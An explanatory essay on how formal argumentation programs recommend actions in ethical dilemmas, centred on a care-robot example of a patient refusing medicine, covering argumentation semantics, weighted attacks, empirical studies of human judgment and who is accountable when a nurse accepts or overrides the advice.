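# Human override of machine recommendations in formal ethical reasoning, and who is accountable

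## The problem, its terms and the example of a refused medicine

Formal ethical reasoning uses explicit rules, arguments and numbers to work out what someone ought to do when duties conflict. Some computer programs do this and recommend the action that their reasoning supports best. A person may accept the recommendation or override it by deciding to do something else. Much of the work takes its examples from medicine, where a patient's wishes and health can favor different actions.

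Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) give one such example in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*. A care robot brings medicine that would very likely help a severely ill patient with reduced mental capacity, but the patient is very reluctant and refuses it. The program compares giving the medicine with not giving it, and not giving it comes out a little ahead (9 against 7), so the program "slightly" recommends respecting the refusal. Baldi and colleagues add that a human operator could of course override this to put the patient's welfare ahead of the patient's autonomy.

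The one-sentence remark about the operator leaves two questions open. How should a program give its advice so that a person can reject it for good reasons? Who is accountable for the choice, whether the person accepts or rejects the advice?

The patient is invented, and Baldi and colleagues assume the figures. They ask whether the robot should try to persuade the patient or respect the refusal, but the two actions in their code are giving the medicine and not giving it. A nurse can respect a refusal at noon and come back at two to talk it over, but the code has no way to represent that. Read literally, an override here means giving medicine to someone who is still refusing it.

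### Duties that can conflict

The usual way to describe such a conflict goes back to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) described someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and, on the way, has a chance to prevent a serious accident. Most people would break the promise and think themselves justified, but they would still think that promises count. Ross called the duty to keep the promise a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. He meant a real feature of the situation, and he apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a duty that only seems to be there at first sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes it as a consideration for or against an act, which people have to weigh against the others.

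Ross's own list, which he did not claim was complete, covers keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, improving oneself and not harming others. He thought the duty not to harm was more stringent than the duty to do good. But he wrote that in a particular case "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is on the whole right or wrong. He compared the judgment to finding a poem beautiful, which nobody does by adding up its merits and defects. In his view, the most a person can reach is a considered opinion, and acting on it means taking a moral risk.

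That gives a programmer no rule to implement. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected more sharply that if intuition settles every conflict, people can do whatever they feel like and then declare that the duty on their side was the weightiest. The objection applies to overrides too, since a nurse who departs from a recommendation because beneficence "felt stronger" has given no reason that anyone else could check. But Ross's point also applies to the program. If no formula yields the verdict, a result of 9 against 7 doesn't settle the case, and somebody still has to form an opinion about this patient.

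Biomedical ethics uses a shorter list, set out in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for autonomy (let patients make their own decisions about their care), beneficence (promote the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (do the patient no harm) and justice (share out care and its burdens fairly). As Anderson and colleagues point out, three of these were already on Ross's list, and respect for autonomy reflects medicine's move away from paternalism. The four principles have no fixed ranking, though some ethicists have tried to supply one. In 1995, R. M. Veatch proposed first balancing principles of the same kind, such as beneficence and non-maleficence, and then giving strict priority to the principles that do not concern consequences. Under that ordering, autonomy would presumably take priority in the refused-medicine case. Baldi and colleagues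 avoid ranking the principles in advance and attach weights only to the facts of the situation, such as the risk to the patient and the refusal.

How much a refusal should count depends on how autonomous it is. Anderson and colleagues consider a refusal fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and what will probably happen without treatment, no outside pressure such as a lack of money forces the choice, and the choice does not come from pain, the effects of medication, or an irrational fear that will likely pass. In one of their examples, a man's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and they conclude that his carers must accept this. In another, a man refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer, and they conclude that his carers should try again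 to change his mind.

The patient in the refused-medicine case has reduced mental capacity, which bears on these conditions. But in Baldi and colleagues' example, the patient's mental condition goes into the estimate of risk, while the figure for the refusal measures only how reluctant the patient is. The refusal counts just as much if the patient doesn't understand what he or she is refusing. From a medical point of view, this seems a serious gap, and it gives a nurse who finds the patient confused a good reason to override the recommendation.

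### Arguments and attacks

The example uses a version of assumption-based argumentation (ABA), which builds arguments from fixed rules and from assumptions that other arguments can attack. In ABA, an argument derives a conclusion from one or more assumptions, using facts and rules. In the refused-medicine case, the assumptions are the ethical principles. One argument leads from acting beneficently and the high risk to giving the medicine, and another leads from respecting autonomy and the refusal to not giving it.

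An argument attacks another when its conclusion contradicts an assumption the other needs. A set of arguments and the attacks among them is an argument graph. Here the attacks come from two further rules, that giving medicine to a patient who refuses it contradicts respect for autonomy, and that withholding it from a patient at risk contradicts acting beneficently. The argument for each action therefore attacks the principle that supports the other. If the patient had not refused, the conflict would disappear, and giving the medicine would satisfy both principles.

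In Baldi and colleagues' account, experts write the rules, and arguments can attack only assumptions, not rules. A nurse who thinks a rule is wrong therefore cannot challenge it within the graph and has to override the result from outside it.

### Programs that advise on ethics

Anderson and colleagues started with a program for utilitarian arithmetic, which they named Jeremy. For each person an action would affect, the user entered a rough estimate of the pleasure or displeasure and of how likely it was. The program multiplied the two figures for each person, added up the results and picked the action with the highest total. The researchers moved on because most ethicists reject some of the conclusions this method can reach. For example, it is easy to construct a case in which it permits killing one person to save five.

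Anderson and colleagues' next program, MedEthEx (2005), dealt with a case very close to the refused medicine. When a competent adult patient had rejected a treatment that a health worker recommended, the program determined whether the worker should accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. It used a rule learned from cases on which ethicists agreed. MedEthEx's two options match the question that Baldi and colleagues pose better than their own code does, and Anderson and colleagues did not include forced treatment as an option.

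Anderson and Anderson (2008), in *ETHEL*, described a system called EthEl that reminded elderly patients to take their medicine and worked out when a refusal was serious enough to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. In *Scientific American*, they also described a robot that uses an ethical principle to determine how often to remind a patient. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) then reported putting the approach into both a simulated and a real eldercare robot. They expected ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another. That may be true of reminders, but it is less obvious when a sick and possibly confused patient says no, because the disagreement there is about how much the refusal counts, whether the carer is a robot or a person.

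Other researchers came to the subject from the study of argument, especially legal argument. Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation frameworks of 2003 modelled arguments that promote or demote particular values. Verheij (2016), in *Arguments for Ethical Systems Design*, treated an ethical decision as an argument whose strength depends on the context and on an ordering of values. He also used the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and full ethical systems. An implicit system is one that its designers have restricted to the right kind of behaviour, such as a cash machine that pays out only to the person entitled to the money. A full system contains an explicit ethical model and can justify its judgments when considerations conflict. Verheij thought the technical hurdles to full systems were huge. Baldi and colleagues' program contains a small explicit model, with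 rules that experts wrote by hand for a single dilemma.

### Four roles for a program

These programs differ in how much of the decision they leave to people. A program can list the options and the principle that each one gives up. This is roughly the aim Baldi and colleagues describe, since they want their program to disentangle ethical conflicts, not to solve them in the human's place. A program can also recommend an option, as MedEthEx did and as theirs does once the weights are entered. It can act unless someone vetoes the action. For example, the care robot might withhold the medicine, record the refusal and move to the next bed unless a nurse stopped it within five minutes. Or it can act alone, as EthEl did when it issued a reminder or notified the overseer, although notifying the overseer left the harder decision to a person.

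The difference between recommending an action and acting unless vetoed is clearest when the nurse is busy. If the nurse never looks at the screen, a recommendation has no effect, but a robot that acts unless vetoed goes ahead. An override in the strict sense requires a recommendation and a person with the power to depart from it. A list without a recommendation gives the nurse nothing to override. A veto is close to an override, but the nurse has to notice the planned action in time to stop it.

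Anderson and colleagues gave four practical reasons for building advisors first. An advisor can serve a small group of people in a limited range of situations. The public will probably accept it more easily, because human beings still make the decisions and so remain the only moral agents. Its users can supply the facts it needs. And when experts disagree about a dilemma, the advisor can pass it on to the person. Their long-term goal was still a machine that follows ethical principles itself. Baldi and colleagues, by contrast, call it a crucial feature of their approach that the program does not replace the human.

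### Who answers for the choice

Suppose the nurse accepts the slight recommendation, and the patient goes without the medicine and gets much worse. People will want to know who was responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

An agent is morally responsible for an outcome if the agent is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) lists the factors in that judgment: how far the agent caused the outcome, and whether the agent was aware of the bad consequences, intended them, acted freely and appreciated that the act was wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it. Boissier and colleagues give only a circular definition, the state of being accountable. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm or bear a penalty for it. Boissier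 and colleagues noted in 2017 that artificial agents were goods in law and not legal persons. Any liability would therefore have to come through rules on defective products, the actions of things or animals, or one person's liability for another's actions.

In the refused-medicine case, accountability, blame and liability can fall on different people. The nurse made the choice at the bedside and will probably have to account for it to a manager or the family. Whether the nurse also deserves blame depends a good deal on what he or she could have known. The screen may have shown a slight preference for not giving the medicine, without indicating that the patient's confusion had not affected the weight given to the refusal. The hospital chose the program and decided how many nurses worked on the ward. A court might make the hospital pay for a nurse's mistake even if its managers had done nothing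 blameworthy. The developer might be liable for a defect in the software, such as a weight on the wrong scale.

The expert who wrote the rules may deserve more of the blame than the nurse if the underlying problem was that no rule dealt with the patient's capacity. But the family will probably never learn the expert's name, and unless the hospital recorded who wrote which rule, nobody will ask the expert to explain the omission.

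Whether the choice was right is a separate question. Ross held that if fuller knowledge would have shown a different act to be right, that act was the right one, but a person who did what the evidence supported deserves no blame. So a nurse can be wrong without being to blame, whether by following the recommendation or by overriding it. Conversely, a nurse who overrides the machine out of irritation, and whose patient then recovers, may have done the right thing without deserving credit.

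## How argumentation semantics sorts conflicting duties

A program with one argument for giving the medicine and another for withholding it needs a rule for which arguments to accept. Such a rule is called an argumentation semantics, and the standard ones come from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, took as his guiding idea the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He treated arguments as points with no inner structure, joined only by attacks.

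### Dung's definitions

Three arguments concern the refusal. Argument A is that the patient refuses, so the nurse should not give the medicine. Argument B is that the notes record delirium, so the refusal doesn't count. Argument C is that those notes belong to the patient in the next bed. C attacks B, and B attacks A.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument, so {C} defends A. An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members. {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because A does not attack B, which attacks it. The empty set is always admissible, since it has no members.

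A complete set is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. {C} is admissible but not complete, because it defends A but does not contain it. The grounded set is the smallest complete set, and a program can build it in steps. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, strikes out whatever those arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been struck out, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it accepts C, strikes out B and then accepts A. If F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, the grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. Starting from the empty set, F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process stops.

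A preferred set is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. A stable set is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In the example, {A, C} is both preferred and stable.

The definitions give different results when arguments attack one another in a circle. Dung's example of a tie is the "Nixon diamond": one argument is that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. A circle of three arises if one doctor calls a second unreliable, the second calls a third unreliable, and the third calls the first unreliable.

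| Kind of set | C attacks B, B attacks A | A and B attack each other | A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | ∅, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} | ∅, {A}, {B}, {C} |
| Admissible | ∅, {C}, {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} | ∅ |
| Complete | {A, C} | ∅, {A}, {B} | ∅ |
| Grounded | {A, C} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred | {A, C} | {A}, {B} | ∅ |
| Stable | {A, C} | {A}, {B} | none |

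Dung showed that every graph has at least one preferred set, though it may be empty. A stable set may not exist, as in the circle of three, and a program that looks for one then returns no answer. Baldi and colleagues use stable sets for the refused medicine, which has two. They also wrongly define the grounded set as the least admissible set, which would make it empty in every graph, even the first one, where nothing attacks C. This error doesn't affect their example.

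### The refused medicine as rules and assumptions

Dung's definitions take the attacks as given, whereas assumption-based argumentation (ABA) derives them from the rules. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement that counts against it. An argument for the contrary attacks every argument that uses the assumption.

In the version without weights, Baldi and colleagues have two assumptions, "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently". Their contraries amount to "autonomy violated" and "beneficence violated". There are six rules, and the first two are plain facts:

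1. The patient refuses the medicine.
2. The risk is high.
3. If the risk is high and one acts beneficently, give the medicine.
4. If the patient refuses and one respects autonomy, do not give it.
5. Giving the medicine to a patient who refuses it violates autonomy.
6. Not giving it when the risk is high violates beneficence.

One argument starts from acting beneficently. Rules 2 and 3 lead to giving the medicine, and rules 1 and 5 then lead to "autonomy violated", so this argument attacks every argument that relies on respecting autonomy. Another argument starts from respecting autonomy. Rules 1 and 4 lead to not giving the medicine, and rules 2 and 6 then lead to "beneficence violated", so this argument attacks every argument that relies on acting beneficently.

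Of the four possible combinations of the two assumptions, two give stable sets. Giving the medicine follows from keeping only beneficence, and not giving it follows from keeping only autonomy. Keeping both assumptions fails because arguments from each attack the other. Keeping neither fails because a stable set has to attack whatever it leaves out, and the two facts alone attack nothing. The Nixon diamond has the same structure.

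The conflict disappears if the patient does not refuse. Without rule 1, rules 4 and 5 cannot apply, and neither can rule 6, because no argument leads to withholding the medicine. No attacks remain, so the only stable set keeps both principles. The conflict also disappears if the patient refuses but the risk is not high. In that case rules 3 and 6 do not apply, and neither does rule 5, so the program keeps both principles and withholds the medicine.

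The dilemma arises only when both facts hold, and the unweighted version does not represent degrees of either. A patient who grumbles and turns away the cup produces the same graph as one who knocks it out of the nurse's hand. Baldi and colleagues use weights to distinguish such patients.

### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When a semantics allows several extensions, the program needs a further rule to reach a verdict. *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010) defines the two usual rules. Sceptical acceptance admits an argument only if it belongs to every extension, and credulous acceptance admits it if it belongs to at least one.

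In the case of the refused medicine, a sceptical program accepts two facts the nurse already knew, that the patient refuses and that the risk is high, because they hold in both stable sets. It accepts neither action. A credulous program accepts giving the medicine and also accepts not giving it. Neither program presents one action as best supported, so there is no recommendation to override. A carelessly written program might stop at the first stable set it found and display the action that followed from it. That would look like a recommendation, although the choice depended only on the order of the search.

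In other cases one semantics yields a recommendation and another does not. Suppose, leaving the risk aside, that the notes do record delirium, which counts against the refusal. The day doctor writes that the delirium came from a fever and has passed. The night doctor writes that it came from a sedative, not a fever, and has worn off. The doctors contradict each other about the cause, but each gives a reason to count the refusal. The grounded set is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves the process nothing to start from. There are two preferred sets, one with each doctor's account, and both include the argument for respecting the refusal. A program that applies preferred semantics sceptically therefore recommends withholding the medicine, while a program that applies grounded semantics to the same notes recommends nothing. The person who chose the semantics therefore determined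 whether the nurse has a recommendation to override.

Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement, and they disagree about whether to accept its conclusion. The argument for accepting it is that the delirium is over whichever doctor is right, but two contradictory accounts also give some reason to distrust both. Rahwan and colleagues cite John Horty, who wrote in 2002 that most people he had shown such an example were suspicious of the conclusion, though he had done no formal survey. At a bedside the doubt seems easy to resolve, since the nurse can talk to the patient for two minutes.

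### Ranking the values

The refused medicine case remains a tie under all of these rules, so something outside the graph has to break it. Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation uses a ranking of values. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, which tests the method on students, sets out the definitions. Each argument promotes one value, such as life or property. An audience is a ranking of the values. When one argument attacks another, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The program then applies Dung's definitions, counting only the successful attacks.

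Suppose the argument for giving the medicine promotes welfare and the argument for withholding it promotes autonomy. For an audience that puts autonomy first, only the attack on the argument for giving succeeds. The only preferred set then contains the argument for withholding, so the program recommends withholding the medicine. For an audience that puts welfare first, it recommends giving it. If an audience ranks the two values equally, both attacks succeed and the program again has no single recommendation.

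Bench-Capon called an argument objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred set for every audience, and subjectively acceptable if it belongs to some preferred set for at least one audience. Both arguments about the medicine are only subjectively acceptable. A nurse who overrides an autonomy-first recommendation can therefore agree with the program about every fact and rule and disagree only about the ranking of values. The semantics doesn't determine which ranking is right, or whether the program should use the hospital's, the nurse's or the patient's. Weighting the facts instead avoids that question, but a nurse may still want to know why a given amount of reluctance should offset a given amount of risk.

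### How people judge the same arguments

Experiments can test whether people accept the arguments that a semantics accepts. The results don't settle how anyone ought to reason, but they are relevant to overrides, because a nurse who draws a different conclusion from the same arguments may reject a recommendation without disagreeing about ethics.

Rahwan and colleagues were the first to test this. They asked 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai to rate, on a seven-point scale, how sure they were of a conclusion. In one of the six sets of arguments, the first argument is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she has a large bill. The counterargument is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit it. The reply is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. Across the six sets, average confidence in the first argument's conclusion was 5.9 when people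 saw only that argument, 4.0 after the counterargument and 5.2 after the reply.

The fall and the recovery fit every standard semantics, but none predicts an incomplete recovery. Rahwan and colleagues suggested that seeing one objection, even a refuted one, may prompt people to think of others. They concluded that a program arguing with people may do better not to raise objections it can answer. Leaving them out might make a program more persuasive, but it would be bad practice in one that advises nurses.

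In a second study, 47 people saw either this simple pattern or floating reinstatement, in which two replies contradict each other. The two patterns restored confidence about equally well. Rahwan and colleagues took this as evidence for preferred over grounded semantics. If they are right, many people would side with the patient in the example of the two doctors and would find it odd that a program using grounded semantics recommended nothing.

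In pilot studies reported in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) asked 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation about the attacks in those materials. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts saw the supposedly one-way attacks as one-way, and most saw them as mutual. So the people in Dubai may have been judging different graphs from the ones Rahwan and colleagues drew.

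Cramer and Guillaume chose arguments for their own experiment whose attacks most people in the pilots had read as intended. They gave these arguments to 130 students in Luxembourg, who accepted, rejected or stayed undecided about each one, discussed it in a small group and then answered again alone. Preferred semantics again predicted the answers better than grounded semantics. A third rule, CF2 semantics, seemed to do better still, but only 25 students saw the one set of arguments for which CF2 and preferred semantics predict different answers. CF2 divides the graph into clusters of arguments that attack one another in circles. Within each cluster, it accepts as many arguments as it can without a conflict, whether or not they counter the attacks on them. In the circle of three doctors, it accepts any one of the three, while preferred semantics accepts none.

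The advantage over grounded semantics disappeared with harder material. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to imagine looking for treasure on an island whose inhabitants accuse one another of lying. The students saw 12 argument graphs, both as text and as diagrams, with three to eight arguments each and 60 in total. CF2 predicted 75.5% of the answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%. Guessing would get about a third right.

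The averages combine two ways of answering. Grounded semantics leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so anyone who ticked "undecided" at the first sign of doubt agreed with it most of the time. After setting aside 12 students whose answers were often incoherent, Cramer and Guillaume counted 22 who answered in roughly this way and 27 who did not. For the 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of the answers and grounded semantics 73.1%. *SCF2* (2019), a technical report that proposes a variant of CF2, gives the breakdown by graph. In 11 of the 12 graphs, most of the 27 agreed with CF2. The exception contained a circle of six arguments, where only 33% agreed with CF2 and 60% agreed with the variant. On that graph, the variant gives the same result as preferred semantics.

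None of this shows what people do with a plain tie, which is the form the refused-medicine case takes. Before the island experiment, Cramer and Guillaume showed the students two islanders accusing each other and taught them to mark both arguments "undecided". This didn't favor any of the semantics being compared, since all of them treat a tie that way. But a nurse who is undecided must still either give the medicine or withhold it.

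The researchers also chose treasure islands to keep general knowledge out, whereas a nurse brings a good deal of it to the bedside. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, found that people's judgments of arguments in plain English matched the formal verdict in most cases. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks* attributes the important deviations to what people already knew about the subject. It also describes work by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which a significant share of people accepted arguments that conflicted with each other, which all of Dung's semantics rule out. Rosenfeld and Kraus thought that some of these people were trying to look impartial.

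The tests of value-based argumentation come closest to the medical case, because their arguments are about what someone ought to do. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with students in Argentina. The first, with 64 students, concerned a diabetic who has lost her insulin and wants to take some from an acquaintance's empty house. Bench-Capon's method predicted about 70% of the students' verdicts on the arguments. A cruder rule, which ignored attacks between arguments and picked those that promoted the student's favourite value, predicted about 72%. In the second experiment, with 62 students and the same story, Bench-Capon's method did better, predicting 69% of verdicts to the cruder rule's 63%. The students also didn't always assign exactly one value to each argument. In the first experiment, 31% thought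 that the argument for taking the insulin and replacing it later promoted both life and property.

The third experiment, with 56 students, used a case where the two rules give different results. One argument was that a court should convict a man because the evidence shows his guilt. A second argument attacked the first by objecting that whoever collected the evidence broke the law, so the court cannot use it. Nothing attacks the objection, so under Bench-Capon's method every audience should accept it, and an audience that ranks evidence above legal procedure should accept both arguments. Of the students, 45% accepted only the argument for conviction, 27% only the objection and 14% both. Nine students read the values as intended and ranked evidence higher, and eight of them accepted only the argument for conviction.

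When an argument attacks another that promotes a higher-ranked value, people apparently treat the attacking argument as defeated, whereas Bench-Capon's method only lets the attacked argument survive. The difference doesn't matter for the refused medicine, because the two arguments attack each other, so both rules give the same result whenever the audience ranks one value above the other.

The last experiment is a bigger problem for a program that stores a ranking. In it, 74 students received two versions of a court case with the same structure and values. The first argument favoured acquittal in one version and conviction in the other. About a fifth of the students changed the relative importance of evidence and legal procedure between versions, mostly by moving between ranking them equally and putting one first. The changes tended to favour the more lenient side. The numbers are small, but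 if nurses do the same, the ranking a hospital collects from them in a training room may not be the one they apply when a frightened patient refuses.

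## How weights turn a dilemma into a recommendation

Without weights, the case of the refused medicine ends in a tie between giving the medicine and withholding it. Baldi and colleagues use numerical weights to break the tie and reach their "slight" recommendation. Their method builds on *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010), which extended Dung's graphs by giving every attack a weight.

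### Attacks that a person may ignore

Dunne and colleagues give the example of a family deciding whether to buy a house. The argument for buying is that the house is affordable, large enough and in a good location. The argument against is that it has subsidence that would be far too expensive to fix. Each argument attacks the other, so Dung's definitions treat them alike. Few buyers would see a tie, though, since the subsidence weakens the case for buying far more than the location weakens the case against.

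In a weighted argument system, every attack has a positive number that represents how reluctant someone would be to ignore it. The inconsistency budget, written β, is the total weight of attacks that the user is willing to ignore. A set of arguments is acceptable within the budget if the user can remove attacks with a total weight of at most β so that the set is an extension of the remaining graph under the chosen semantics. With β = 0, the results are the same as Dung's.

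Suppose the subsidence argument attacks with weight 8 and the argument for buying attacks with weight 2. With no budget, the grounded set is empty. With a budget of 2, the family can ignore the weaker attack, and the grounded set then contains the subsidence argument. Accepting the argument for buying takes a budget of 8. Dunne and colleagues prefer the solution that needs the smaller budget, so the family should not buy the house.

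Budgets also help when a graph has no stable set at all, as with the three doctors who call one another unreliable. Baldi and colleagues use a circle of this kind in which A attacks B with weight 2, B attacks C with weight 1 and C attacks A with weight 4. There are eight ways to ignore some, all or none of these attacks:

| Attacks ignored | Total weight | Attacks that remain | Stable set |
|---|---|---|---|
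| None | 0 | All three | None |
| B on C | 1 | A on B, C on A | {B, C} |
| A on B | 2 | B on C, C on A | {A, B} |
| A on B, B on C | 3 | C on A | {B, C} |
| C on A | 4 | A on B, B on C | {A, C} |
| B on C, C on A | 5 | A on B | {A, C} |
| A on B, C on A | 6 | B on C | {A, B} |
| All three | 7 | None | {A, B, C} |

A budget of 1 is enough to ignore B's accusation against C. Nobody else accuses C, so C is acceptable. C's accusation then rules out A, which makes B safe from A and gives the set {B, C}. A budget of 2 also allows {A, B}, and a budget of 4 also allows {A, C}. Of the three sets, {B, C} needs the smallest budget.

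Baldi and colleagues also arrive at {A, B}, but their working is wrong. With a budget of 3, they discard A's attack on B and B's attack on C, then claim that {A, B} attacks C. But B's attack was the only one on C, and C's attack on A remains, so the resulting graph supports {B, C}. {A, B} is within the budget because it requires discarding only A's attack on B, which uses 2 of the 3.

If the program in this example recommends {B, C} and a person overrides it by choosing {A, C}, that person has to ignore an attack of weight 4 when ignoring one of weight 1 would have been enough, and a colleague could reasonably ask why.

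The extra choices make some questions harder to answer. An unweighted graph has exactly one grounded set, which a program can find quickly, but a weighted graph can have several. With a budget of 2, the doctors' graph has three: the empty set, {B, C} and {A, B}. Dunne and colleagues proved that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of a weighted graph's grounded sets is NP-complete, even when the graph has no circles. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large graph. That hardly matters for the refused medicine, because a program can try every combination of its two attacks in an instant.

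### From facts to attacks

In Baldi and colleagues' weighted version of assumption-based argumentation, people assign weights to facts, such as the risk or the refusal, and the program works out the weights of the attacks from these.

The calculation needs two operations. The first, ⊗, combines the weights of the statements an argument uses to give the weight of any attack it makes. The second, ⊕, combines the weights of the attacks that the user ignores, and the result must not exceed the budget. The two operations and a set of permitted values form a semiring. Each operation has a neutral value that leaves other values unchanged. The operation ⊗ distributes over ⊕, as multiplication does over addition, and using ⊗ to combine any value with the neutral value of ⊕ gives that neutral value, just as multiplying by zero gives zero.

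In Baldi and colleagues' program, ⊗ takes the minimum and ⊕ takes the maximum. An argument is therefore as strong as the weakest fact in it, and the combined weight of several ignored attacks is the weight of the heaviest one. The neutral value is infinity for the minimum, since min(7, ∞) = 7, and zero for the maximum. Every assumption has infinite weight, including the principles in the refused-medicine case. This means that adding a principle to an argument doesn't change the argument's strength, not that the principle outweighs everything else.

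Using the maximum also changes what a budget means. In the doctors' graph, ignoring all three attacks requires a budget of 7 if the program adds the weights, but only 4 if it takes the largest. Under the maximum, a user with a budget of 4 could therefore trust all three doctors. Such a budget limits how serious any single ignored attack may be, but not how many attacks the user ignores.

### The refused medicine in numbers

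Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 and a refusal of 0.9. Their code accepts only whole numbers, so these become 7 and 9. The rules are the same as in the unweighted version, except that "risk" with a number replaces "high risk". The program calculates four weights:

| Conclusion | What it rests on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | Risk (7), acting beneficently (∞) | 7 |
| Do not give it | Refusal (9), respecting autonomy (∞) | 9 |
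| Autonomy violated | Giving the medicine (7), refusal (9) | 7 |
| Beneficence violated | Not giving it (9), risk (7) | 7 |

The last two conclusions are the attacks, and each weighs 7.

With no budget, the program finds the same two stable sets as before. With a budget of 7, it can ignore both attacks, whose combined weight is max(7, 7) = 7, and it finds a third set that keeps both principles. From this set it derives both giving the medicine and not giving it, but a nurse cannot do both.

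None of this favors either action. Keeping only autonomy or only beneficence carries no penalty. Baldi and colleagues suggest that in more complicated cases an operator could check which principles hold in most of the extensions, but here each principle holds in two of the three.

The attacks tie because both rest on the same two facts, the risk and the refusal. The program concludes that giving the medicine violates autonomy by combining the risk, which is the reason to give it, with the refusal, which makes giving it a violation. It concludes that withholding the medicine violates beneficence by combining the same facts in the opposite order. Any method of combining their weights that ignores order therefore gives both attacks the same weight. The minimum gives 7 for each, the maximum 9, the sum 16 and the product 63. A method that depended on order, such as using the weight of whichever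 fact came first, could separate the attacks, but then the advice would depend on how the programmer happened to arrange the rules.

Even attacks of unequal weight would not have broken the tie. Baldi and colleagues use stable sets, and when two arguments attack each other, each is a stable set by itself, so no attack has to be ignored, whatever the attacks weigh. In the house example, the budget broke the tie because the grounded set was empty at the start and the family had to ignore an attack to reach any conclusion.

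The recommendation comes from a further step, outside the argumentation semantics. Baldi and colleagues compare the weights of the two actions, 9 for withholding the medicine and 7 for giving it, and recommend the action with the larger weight. Each action rests on a single weighted fact, so its weight is just the number entered for that fact. In this case, the nurse could get the same advice by checking whether the refusal figure is higher than the risk figure. The arguments are still useful because they show which principle each action gives up.

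A person who overrides the recommendation therefore picks a set that the semantics accepts on the same terms as the recommended one. The nurse can agree with every fact, rule and weight, without needing a larger budget, and reject only the last step, in which the larger number determines the recommendation. Baldi and colleagues seem to accept this, because they present the override as the choice of an operator who wishes to put beneficence first. The program's logic also gives the hospital no grounds for calling the override a mistake, so any grounds would have to come from the patient's situation.

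Other methods build the numbers into the semantics. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) notes that versions of assumption-based argumentation with preferences can break a tie between mutual attacks before the program looks for extensions. The paper instead proposes giving each assumption an initial strength and repeatedly adjusting it for the strengths of its attackers and supporters. If the values converge, they become the assumptions' final strengths.

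One formula they use, called DF-QuAD, shows how much the choice of method can matter. For an assumption with one attacker and no supporters, the final strength is the initial strength multiplied by one minus the attacker's final strength. Suppose respect for autonomy has an initial strength of 0.9, acting beneficently has 0.7, and the two attack each other. If their final strengths are x and y, then x = 0.9(1 − y) and y = 0.7(1 − x), which gives about 0.73 for autonomy and 0.19 for beneficence. The gap that Baldi and colleagues call slight becomes a ratio of almost four to one. This version puts weights on the principles, which they wanted to avoid, but it starts from the same two numbers. For the same patient, a nurse would probably hesitate longer before overriding a recommendation shown as 0.73 against 0.19 than one shown as 0.9 against 0.7.

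### How easily the advice reverses

The program only compares two numbers, so its advice changes when the risk figure exceeds the refusal figure. In the worked example, the risk would have to rise from 7 to above 9.

Baldi and colleagues give different risks for two patients with the same ratings. When they introduce the system that estimates risk, they describe a patient in a severe condition (90%) with reduced mental capacity (80%) and put the risk at 95%. In the worked example, they assume a risk of 0.7. With 95 for the risk and 90 for the refusal, both attacks weigh 90, keeping both principles carries a penalty of 90, and the program recommends giving the medicine by 95 to 90.

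The ten-point scale in the code does not allow 9.5. Rounding it down to 9 produces a tie, while rounding it up makes the program recommend giving the medicine. A hundred-point scale would fix this, but the programmer would have to notice the problem first.

The outputs 0.7 and 95% can't both be right for the same two ratings, even as illustrations, and the recommendation depends on which one the program uses.

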